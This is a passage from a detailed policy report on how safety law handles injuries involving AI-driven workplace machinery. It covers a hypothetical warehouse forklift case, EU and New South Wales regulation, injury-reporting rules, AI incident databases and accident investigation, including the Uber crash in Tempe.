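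Other requirements in the Regulation are relevant to the forklift example. A machine's control system must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, even if it learns. The machine must be able to keep a record of safety software versions loaded after sale for five years. It must also be able to keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. The authorities can request both. A customer that makes a substantial modification, physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's duties. The manager probably did not make a substantial modification by switching off the zone, if the manufacturer supplied the switch and expected customers to use it.

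The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for employers. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and it focuses on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A program that ranks warehouse pickers by speed would normally count as high-risk. A program that sends each task to the nearest worker may not, because location is not really a trait, but the program may affect that worker's safety just as much.

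A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it;
- monitor the system, and if it appears to present a risk, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use;
- keep the logs that it controls for at least six months;
- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at work.

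The hard part of human oversight is giving supervisors the authority to intervene. A supervisor who sees that the software is sending people into a dangerous aisle, but cannot pause it without missing a delivery target, does not provide the oversight that the EU AI Act describes. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

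These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendments also aimed to leave AI in machinery mainly to the machinery rules, so that manufacturers would not face overlapping requirements. In a warehouse, the AI Act will therefore matter more for the software that directs the pickers than for the forklift's vision model. If the forklift hit the picker today, neither the Machinery Regulation nor the deployers' duties would apply yet, so the inspector would rely on national law under the 1989 directive.

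### EU rules on algorithmic management

The EU has no general law on algorithmic management, but it has one for platform work, such as food delivery through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive of 2024 into national law. The directive requires platforms to evaluate the risks that automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to their workers' safety and health, including accidents and physical strain, and to take preventive measures. It also bars platforms from using these systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers.

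That ban would make sense for warehouse quotas too, but the directive covers only platforms. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workplaces generally. The Commission consulted employers and unions, and planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act covering the subject by the end of 2026. The Parliament and national governments would still have to agree to any proposal, and countries would then probably need time to pass their own laws.

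### New South Wales: a duty for digital work systems

Australia's states and territories write their own safety laws, most of them based on a shared model. The main duty falls on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", a wider term than employer, and it protects contractors as well as employees. In February 2026 New South Wales became the first state to add a duty specifically about software, according to the law firm Mallesons in *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*.

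NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Because the definition includes automation, inspectors should not have to find out whether a forklift runs on a trained model or on fixed rules. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies only if the software counts as AI.

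Section 19(3)(c1), an addition to the primary duty, requires businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The addition probably changes little. *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, from the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, describes it as clarifying a duty that already applied, and many of the lawyers and commentators whom Mallesons describes thought it unnecessary for that reason. The state's treasurer told Parliament that the bill would put the point "beyond doubt".

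Section 21A goes further. It applies when a digital work system allocates work, and it requires the business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that this does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. The business must also consider whether the allocation creates or results in any of four risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance;
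- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

Section 21A addresses a problem that American quota laws mostly miss. A target of 450 picks an hour could be an unreasonable metric even if it left time for the bathroom and broke no other safety rule. The section could still apply if the target moved during the shift, because the business has to consider the metric's effect rather than write down a number in advance. However, the Act does not define "excessive" or "unreasonable", and the second part of the section only requires the business to consider the four risks. To punish a business that considered them and kept the quota, prosecutors would have to show that the allocation put workers at risk and that the business could reasonably have done more.

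A business that never considered the system's risks would be easier to catch. In *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026), the law firm Holding Redlich says such a business could be in breach even if no one was injured. The firm expects inspectors to ask whether the business assessed the system's effects on fatigue and stress, decided on controls and checked that they worked. It also interprets "allocation" to include the time a worker is given for a task. The firm thinks a business can't pass the duty to its supplier, so it must be able to explain how the system works and why it was set up that way, which would be difficult for a warehouse whose vendor treats the routing logic as a trade secret.

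### Union inspections and whether the Act is in force

The most disputed part of the Act lets union officials with a safety entry permit require a business to give them reasonable assistance in accessing and inspecting a digital work system. These officials can already enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach, and SafeWork NSW says their existing right to inspect any work system includes digital ones. But they could do little with that right if they could not get into the system.

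Permit holders must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A business does not have to help if doing so would break another law, but a company that refuses without such a reason faces a fine of up to 66,770 Australian dollars. Either side can call in an inspector or take a dispute to the state's Industrial Relations Commission.

Business groups feared that officials would use the power to read emails, payroll records and personnel files. Business NSW also complained in *Heavy‑handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026) that the state was moving ahead of the rest of the country. Mallesons reports that legislators removed "software" from the original bill's definition so that the Act would not cover email and messaging systems, though the firm thinks the limits of the definition are still unclear. The power also covers only systems relevant to a suspected breach, which should exclude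 most payroll files. The argument about confidential business information is harder to dismiss because a routing program may be valuable, but an official who suspects an unsafe pace has good reason to ask how the program works.

The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but most of it is not in force. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* lists only the provisions about preparing guidelines on union inspections as in force. The regulator has to consult the public before it issues them, and as of late May it had not done so. By early December, there was no sign that the government had set a date for the rest to start.

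The sources disagree about whether the new duties can start before the guidelines are published. SafeWork NSW says every remaining provision must start at least a month after it publishes the guidelines, while Holding Redlich wrote in a separate article that the core duties could start earlier. The regulator's account is probably the safer guide, and Mallesons broadly agrees with it. The delay may matter a good deal, because the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, due in March 2027.

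The rest of Australia relies on the general duty for now. FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reports that national guidance from July 2026 warns that changing an existing AI system can change the safety risks, so a vendor's update should prompt a new risk assessment. *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, a statement from the national union federation, the ACTU, reports that an October 2026 review of the model laws called for a national AI strategy covering surveillance, work allocation and work intensity. If the model laws come to cover the same matters, the New South Wales minister must review the state's Act against them.

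### Who must prove what

Australia uses the British phrase "reasonably practicable" but does not follow Britain in putting the burden of proof on the employer. Under the model laws, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the business failed to do something reasonably practicable. New South Wales used to put that burden on the employer. In 2010 Australia's High Court overturned convictions under the state's old law in a case about a farm manager who died when his vehicle overturned on a slope. The court found that the charges had not identified what the employer should have done. The state's 2011 Act moved the burden to the prosecution.

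| Regime | Who must prove what | What it would ask of the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OSHA proves the breach, including what the employer knew or could have known | Did you know that fast forklifts endangered people in the aisles, and could you feasibly have slowed them? |
| Britain | Prosecutors prove exposure to a real risk; the employer proves that it could not reasonably have done more | Why was it not reasonably practicable to keep the slow-down zone on? |
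| European Union | National law decides; the employer must be able to produce its risk assessment | Did you reassess the risks after the update and after switching off the zone, and did you consult the workers? |
| New South Wales | Prosecutors prove exposure and a reasonably practicable step that the business did not take | Which precaution did you leave out? Once section 21A starts: did you consider the workload and targets that your software set? |

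The manager's decision would probably be the centre of the case everywhere, because it is easy to prove and reverse. The warehouse's best argument is also much the same everywhere. It would say that the false stops were themselves dangerous, perhaps because loads shifted when a forklift braked, or because pickers had learned to ignore forklifts that kept stopping for nothing. The warehouse would need evidence of this from the time of the decision. It would also have to explain why it did not use alternatives, such as retuning the zone or closing the aisle to pickers while the forklifts ran at full speed.

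The regimes would differ more if the manager had left the zone on and the updated model had failed to detect the picker. OSHA would have to show that the company could have known about the weakness. In a British court, once the broken leg was established, the warehouse would have to prove that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. In New South Wales, prosecutors would have to name the test that the warehouse should have run and prove that running it was reasonably practicable. An employer with no access to the vision model and no say over its updates might therefore defend itself successfully in Sydney but not in London on the same facts.

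## Reporting the injury

In most countries, when a forklift breaks a picker's leg, the employer has to report the injury, often within a day or so and usually before anyone has looked at what the software did. An inspector can only ask about the slow-down zone after learning of the injury.

### OSHA's deadlines and injury logs

US employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours (eCFR, *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*). Both periods start when the employer, or someone acting for it, learns of the injury and that it came from work. A hospital stay counts only if the hospital formally admits the worker for treatment, not just observation or tests, within 24 hours of the accident.

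Whether the warehouse must report the picker's injury to OSHA depends on how doctors treat it. If surgeons admit the picker that night to pin the bone, the warehouse must report the injury within a day. If the emergency department puts the leg in plaster and sends the picker home, the warehouse need not report it, even though the forklift behaved the same way. According to J. J. Keller (2023), the employer that supervises a temporary worker day to day makes the report, so the warehouse would have to report an admission even if an agency paid the picker.

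OSHA asks for eight things: the name of the establishment, the place, the time, the type of event, how many workers were hurt, their names, a contact person and a brief description. It does not ask about equipment. For the description, one sentence saying that a forklift hit an employee would be enough.

OSHA then either sends an inspector or asks the employer to investigate and report back on remedies, according to OSHA's *2022 & 2023 Summary of Severe Injury Reports*. If OSHA asks the employer to investigate, the warehouse decides how closely to examine the vision model, and the manager who switched off the zone may help examine it.

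Most employers with more than ten workers must also keep an injury log, though some low-hazard industries are exempt. They have seven days to enter any injury that needed more than first aid, kept someone off work or led to restricted duties. The picker's leg injury would go in the log even without a hospital admission, and a strained back should too. An accompanying form has space for what the worker was doing, what happened, and which object or substance caused the harm. The warehouse would presumably write "forklift" in the last space, which would be accurate but wouldn't mention the AI system.

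### Britain's RIDDOR rules

British employers report injuries under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, known as RIDDOR. They must notify HSE of a death or a "specified injury" without delay and send a report within ten days. Specified injuries include any fracture except of a finger, thumb or toe, so the picker's broken leg qualifies even without a hospital admission. If an injury is not on the list but keeps someone from their normal work for more than seven days, the employer has 15 days to report it.

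In Britain, the duty to report an agency worker's injury normally falls on the worker's legal employer. If the agency employs the picker, it may have to report an accident involving a forklift it has never seen, and it would know even less about the software than the warehouse does.

RIDDOR also requires reports of some near misses, which it calls dangerous occurrences, such as the collapse of lifting equipment. A forklift stopping just short of a kneeling picker is not on the list. Some diseases are reportable too, including tendonitis of the hand or forearm caused by repetitive work, but gradual wear to the back is not. The injury rules depend on an identifiable accident, so a back injury that develops over months of working to quotas would probably go unreported in Britain. In the United States, it should at least appear in the employer's log.

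The report form lists kinds of accident, such as being hit by a moving vehicle, and has space for a description. HSE has long estimated that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they should.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

European employers report accidents under national law, and the 1989 Framework Directive requires them to keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for more than three working days. The AI Act also requires a report about the AI system, mainly from the company that made it.

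The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death or serious harm to someone's health. This definition is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. Under Article 73, the provider, which developed the system or sells it under its own name, reports the incident to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

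The provider must report the incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer became aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

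The duty to report to OSHA starts with a visible injury, while the EU duty also requires a judgment about whether the AI system was the likely cause. The vendor has to make that judgment about its own product. It has the system's records but may not know that anyone was hurt until the warehouse calls. The warehouse knows that the picker is hurt but may not know what the system did.

The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting* describes the reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended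 the Act and changed which systems the duty covers.

Article 73 has formally applied since that August date, but it covers almost nothing until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the same start date. High-risk systems that companies sold before then are not covered by the Act unless their design changes significantly.

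Article 73 of the AI Act does not cover the forklift's vision model, because the amendments left AI in machinery mainly to the machinery rules. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect several articles of the Act, including Article 73. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a vendor whose model fails to recognise a kneeling person has no duty under the Act to report the failure.

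The software that ranks the pickers could be covered sooner. If the picker knelt in the aisle to avoid idle time, the ranking system might have led "indirectly" to the broken leg. But its vendor would have to conclude this about an accident it did not see, involving another company's forklift, and would have little reason to volunteer that conclusion.

Some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies to many systems built by the same company that made the underlying general-purpose model, such as a large language model. If a chatbot foreman like the one Sadowski imagined counted as high-risk and sent someone to repair a live machine, its maker might have to report to the AI Office.

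### The road regulator's questions

OSHA's reporting rule excludes motor vehicle accidents on public roads, except in construction zones. If a self-driving van injured a delivery worker on a public road, the employer would enter the injury in its log but would not have to report it to OSHA. The van's manufacturer or operator might have to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

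Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, or with driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash in which, for example, someone died, went to hospital for treatment, or was struck while walking or cycling. NHTSA asks for the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions its system was designed for, and what it was doing before the impact.

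The order covers a crash if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the automation was to blame. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because it thinks the other driver caused it.

NHTSA publishes data on each crash, but companies may claim that the software version, operating conditions and narrative are confidential, and some have had all three redacted. The data also don't include a matching count of miles driven. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and will look worse for that reason alone.

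| Channel | Who reports | The picker's broken leg | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA severe injury report | The employer supervising the picker | Within 24 hours, if the hospital admits the picker for treatment | A short description, about six months later |
| OSHA injury log | The employer supervising the picker | Within seven days | Case details that larger warehouses submit each year, without names |
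| RIDDOR | The picker's employer | Without delay, with a report within ten days | Annual statistics |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The AI system's provider, alerted by the deployer | Not for the forklift; perhaps for the ranking software, from December 2027 | No general publication |
| NHTSA standing order | The vehicle's manufacturer or operator | Not covered, because the warehouse floor is not a public road | Crash-by-crash data, partly redacted |

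### How the software disappears from the record

Employers reported 1,190 severe forklift injuries to OSHA in 2022 and 2023, of which 994 were hospital admissions and 196 were amputations. In one, an operator broke a leg caught between the forklift and a bollard. The published description is a single sentence, and the description of the picker's injury would probably be similar. OSHA's analysts would give both accidents the same code for the source of the injury, which covers powered forklifts, order pickers and platform trucks, with or without a driver.

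If the warehouse were in California or Washington, its report would not be in the federal data. Those data cover about half of US workers, because many states run their own safety programmes. OSHA also warns that some employers don't report injuries, and cautions against treating the figures as representative of American workers.

The codes that US agencies use for sources of injury have had no category exclusively for robots. Surgical robots, for example, share a code with many other kinds of medical equipment, as Layne points out. The 41 robot deaths in Layne's study were spread across the codes for machinery (29), vehicles (7) and other sources (5), so Layne had to search the written descriptions to find them. OSHA used the same version of the codes, 2.01, for its 2022 and 2023 reports.

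The Bureau of Labor Statistics has introduced a third version of its injury coding system. A separate code for robots would make it easier to count injuries involving robots, but it would not show whether a robot's software was trained.

Recording the vendor's name would not help researchers either, because the national census of fatal injuries removes brand names and other proprietary information from its descriptions. Even if an investigator recorded whose vision model a forklift used, nobody could later search the census for deaths involving that model.

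Injury forms in the United States and Britain have no question about whether a trained model made the decision. Near misses usually leave no official record. The haul-truck restart in Western Australia, which hurt nobody, is known because a mining regulator wrote it up. Nobody outside the warehouse would see its near-miss log unless an inspector or a lawyer asked for it.

### Databases of AI incidents

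Several public databases are organised around AI systems rather than injuries. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) combined the three best known. Editors curate two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The third, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, groups news reports about AI incidents and hazards. After removing duplicates, the study counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, with 6,129 from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the other two.

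Federal OSHA received 19,690 reports of severe injuries in just two of those years. Most had nothing to do with AI, but the comparison shows how selective the databases are. They rely on media coverage, so they miss incidents that no journalist wrote about and overrepresent those involving large companies in English-speaking countries. They will probably include a death if a headline mentions a robot, but they probably won't include a picker's broken leg and almost certainly won't include a strained back.

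Databases of AI incidents also include accidents that may not involve AI. The AI Incident Database lists the bear-repellent accident at Amazon's Robbinsville warehouse, although nobody has shown that trained software played a part.

In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework that governments and others can voluntarily use to describe AI incidents. It lists 29 items, only some of which a report must include, covering what happened, who was harmed, how badly, and the system involved. It defines incidents as events in which harm occurred and hazards as those in which it plausibly could have, so the warehouse's near misses could be recorded as hazards if someone submitted them. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) aims to align the EU's reports with the OECD's framework wherever possible. The two might eventually produce comparable records, although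 a common format does not require anyone to report.

### What companies tell investors

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used two AI models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types. In a sample, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's.

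For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Disclosure covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

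The matching favors companies because a general sentence about AI making mistakes can count as disclosure of an injury. Even if a warning about any AI harm had counted, 26% of the incidents would still have had no match. A missing disclosure doesn't show that a company broke the law, because the risk may have been too small to matter to investors.

Materiality is probably the main obstacle to disclosure of workplace injuries. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a single incident is not material to a company of that size, and a broken leg would certainly not be material to Amazon. Tesla had disclosed the risk before 93% of its incidents, but driver assistance is far more central to Tesla's business than warehouse software is to Amazon's.

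Companies that only used an AI system, as the warehouse does, had previously disclosed 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided one. Overall, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, a company can add a standard paragraph about AI risk without changing anything in its warehouses.

### Should injury reports have questions about AI?

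The case for recording the type of software on injury forms is that no other source is likely to count injuries involving AI. Without that record, researchers cannot find out whether trained software injures workers more often than fixed programs do. Small changes to a form can also improve the descriptions. In Layne's data, 10 of the 19 descriptions from 1992 to 2004 named the type of robot, compared with 20 of the 22 from later years, when staff had more space to write. Publishing safety records may also prevent injuries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

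Employers can fairly object that someone who has just seen a colleague die should not have to look up a software version within eight hours. Employers have a week to complete the form that accompanies the injury log, so the questions would fit better there. That form covers far more injuries, perhaps two to three million a year, but most employers could just tick "no automated equipment".

Managers would have to guess whether to tick an "AI" box on an injury report. Layne notes that even "robot" has no unambiguous definition, and a warehouse manager cannot be expected to know whether a forklift's obstacle detection uses machine learning. Some managers would tick the box for any machine that moved by itself, and others would leave it blank because the vendor's brochure didn't mention AI.

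NHTSA's order suggests a way around this, which is to ask about things the employer can observe:

- Was the machine moving without a person controlling it in the 30 seconds before the injury?
- When did its software last change, and to which version?
- Had anyone switched off or altered a safety function?
- Did software assign the task or set its pace?

The employer would need the vendor's help to identify the software and its version. If the employer answered "don't know," OSHA would still learn that the employer was running machinery around its staff without knowing what software was in it. With the version number, OSHA could find other sites running the same software, and investigators could later establish whether a trained model was involved.

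Employers' reluctance to give details is the most serious obstacle. Recording an injury admits no fault, but a written statement that a manager had switched off the slow-down zone would help an inspector prove what the company knew. Some employers would answer vaguely on their lawyers' advice. Employers that reported carefully would then look more dangerous than those that didn't, as already happens in NHTSA's crash data. OSHA could make vague answers less common by leaving the answers out of its published files, but researchers would then lose much of the benefit.

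The fourth question would probably be least useful for injuries that develop gradually, where it is needed most. When a picker's back gives out after months of quotas, software has set the pace of every shift, but the answer would also be "yes" for almost everyone else in the building, injured or not. To learn anything from it, researchers would need the targets and the number of hours people worked under them, which no injury form could supply.

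## Investigating a decision made by software

The authorities may know of an accident only from a one-sentence report. Somebody then has to establish what happened, which in the forklift example means reconstructing what two companies' software did in the few seconds before the collision.

### The steps of an ordinary investigation

Accident investigators in most industries ask what happened, why it happened, and what would stop it happening again. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) applies these questions, taken from fields such as aviation and healthcare, to robots.

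The order of an investigation depends on how quickly evidence spoils. Investigators first secure the scene, keeping people out and leaving the machine where it stopped. They photograph and measure it, and collect whatever won't last, such as tyre marks, computer records and the positions of switches. They interview the injured worker and the witnesses, ideally before they compare accounts, and then the supervisors and mechanics. They then build a timeline from this evidence, test the equipment to settle doubtful points, and recommend changes.

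NIOSH's investigation of the 1984 die-casting death took a similar approach, though it started late. Sanderson and colleagues learned of the death from the county coroner, through a reporting scheme for deaths involving products. An epidemiologist, a mechanical engineer and a safety engineer visited about a month after the accident. They asked the director of manufacturing about training and past injuries, photographed the site, and looked at a second automated machine for comparison. They also interviewed the operator who found the victim, the foreman, the union president, the ambulance and fire crews, and the city's emergency dispatcher. They didn't need a record of the robot's decisions that day because its 27-step program was the same every time.

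Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis for finding causes from a timeline. Investigators draw a graph that links each event to the events that led to it, and include things that should have happened but didn't. They apply the but-for test to every link, not only to the injury. In the forklift example, the graph would include the missing second review of the manager's decision, which a plain list of events would probably leave out.

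### Inspections and no-blame investigations

OSHA inspects a workplace to decide whether to cite the employer. Under the 1970 Act, its inspectors can enter the site, question employees in private and demand records. The Act also gives OSHA only six months after a violation to issue a citation, so an inspector can't wait indefinitely for a vendor to explain its software.

NIOSH's fatality investigations have a different purpose, and they are voluntary, anonymous and end in recommendations. In the 1984 case, state officials had already investigated when the NIOSH team called, and the team stressed that it was doing research. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that they could not have done the work without the employer's cooperation. The investigations are "no-blame" in their consequences more than in their conclusions, since the same team named the dead man's own behaviour as possibly the major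 factor.

The manager who switched off the slow-down zone has good reason to say as little as possible to OSHA, and might explain the false stops more openly to NIOSH. But NIOSH, unlike OSHA, can't make a software vendor hand over its logs. According to Winfield and colleagues, airlines and hospitals deal with part of this problem by keeping safety investigators apart from line management, so that staff can describe a mistake without being disciplined for it.

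The picker might never meet a NIOSH investigator, because the programme mainly studies deaths. Schoonover and colleagues describe two exceptions, in which Washington State's programme wrote up severe injuries involving remote-controlled demolition robots. In one, an operator moving a power cable bumped the controller on his waist against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall.

### What investigators need from the software

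After a collision with an ordinary forklift, the investigator can ask the driver what they saw and why they didn't stop. With a self-driving forklift, the closest substitute for the driver's account is a set of records held by several companies.

| Evidence | Question it helps answer | Likely holder | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images from the last seconds | Was the picker in view? | Forklift, perhaps the vision vendor | New images overwrite them |
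| The vision model's output | Did the model detect a person, and where? | Forklift or vision vendor | Nobody stored it |
| Model version and change notes | What did the update change? | Vision vendor | A newer version replaces the old one |
| Commands from the routing software | Did the software order a stop? | Routing vendor | The vendor deletes its server logs |
| Speed and brake data | Did the forklift obey? | Forklift | Overwriting, or a brake repair |
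| History of the zone setting | Who switched it off, when and why? | Warehouse | The system keeps only the current setting |
| The picker's targets and idle time | Why kneel in the aisle at that moment? | Warehouse | Routine deletion |

An investigator could use the first five items to locate the failure without examining the model's internals. If the images show the picker and the model's output contains no person, the failure was in detection. If the output does contain a person but no stop command followed, the fault lies in the routing software or in the connection between the two systems. If there was a stop command but the speed did not drop, the brakes are the likely cause.

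Those records still wouldn't show whether the update mattered. To find out, the investigator could run the old and new versions of the vision model on the same saved images. If both miss the picker, the update was not a but-for cause. To test the zone, the investigator could put a dummy in the aisle and send a forklift toward it at each speed. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, so the slower forklift might have stopped in time even if the model detected the picker late.

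### Lost records and unreliable reruns

Recorders have limited space and write over their oldest data. An aircraft's flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to Winfield and colleagues. If a warehouse puts a forklift back to work an hour after an accident, the forklift's recorder may write over the data from the accident.

Even a responsible vendor can destroy evidence. If its model fails to detect a kneeling person, the natural response is to correct the model and send the new version to every customer that night. Unless the vendor keeps the old version, nobody can test the one that was running at the time.

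How long records on a remote server are kept depends on the host's retention policy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the AI company Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for suspected misuse or where the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. An OSHA inspector who asked for such logs in the third month would be within the six-month limit but might find them gone. The warehouse should therefore take the forklift out of service on the first day, copy its memory, and write to both vendors asking them to preserve their logs and the exact software version.

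Even with the right version, a rerun may not reproduce the decision. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different instruction. Du and Chen (2026) note in *Audita* that a server handling several requests at once adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change the output. They get exact repeats only by fixing the model and the random settings and running one request at a time on an idle server.

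A frozen vision model is easier to rerun because it normally involves no random choice. But the recorder may have saved compressed images, or only one frame in ten, so the investigator's copy may differ slightly from what the model processed. One successful rerun therefore doesn't prove that the forklift detected the picker on the day of the injury. A better test would be to run the model many times on slightly altered images and count how often it misses the picker.

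### The Tempe reconstruction

The best public example of such an investigation concerns a road accident in which the test driver was at work. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in damages suits.

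Uber gave the investigators data and video covering the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB used these to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
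| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change it had only one position to work from, so it often treated her as stationary even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

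With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, during which the system held back from braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the system sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

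Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The warehouse manager switched off the slow-down zone for a similar reason. In both cases, protection then depended on a person noticing the danger, and in Tempe that person was the operator.

She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the system's status. But her phone had been streaming a television show, and the tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes. A camera facing her showed that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including five of the last six seconds.

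The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it traced her distraction partly to Uber. The company had cameras that could show whether its operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the footage. It had also removed the second operator from its cars. Fortune (2019) reports that this happened less than five months before the crash, and that the testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

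Uber's system had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. These are useful counterfactual tests, but each company ran its own, and Volvo's assumed perfect sensors and a person walking in a straight line at a constant speed.

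The NTSB could explain why the car did not brake using the software's sequence of classifications and Uber's design rules. It did not have to explain why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object the next. This is encouraging for warehouse cases, where an investigator is also unlikely to be able to explain a vision model's inner workings.

The Tempe investigators had other unusual advantages. Uber recorded almost everything because it was testing the car. Volvo's built-in modules separately recorded 8 to 15 seconds of the car's movement, depending on the module, and the NTSB used those records to check Uber's figures. A commercial forklift may have only the vendor's log. The NTSB also took 20 months to adopt its report, more than three times as long as OSHA has to issue a citation.

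### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, because they consider it irresponsible to put robots among people without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft standard for these recorders in robots that interact with people.

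The recorder stores sensor readings, commands to the motors, the motors' actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. Each entry carries both the recorder's time and the robot's, in case their clocks disagree. In a warehouse, a half-second difference between two vendors' clocks would put the recorded position of a forklift travelling at two metres a second off by a metre.

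The draft would need tightening before a safety inspector could rely on it. Recording the decision and its reason is optional, as is recording the robot's version number, so a forklift could comply without storing the information an investigator would most want. When the memory fills up, new records replace the oldest. Each record ends with a checksum, a number computed from its contents that exposes accidental corruption. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone could alter a record and compute a new checksum to match.

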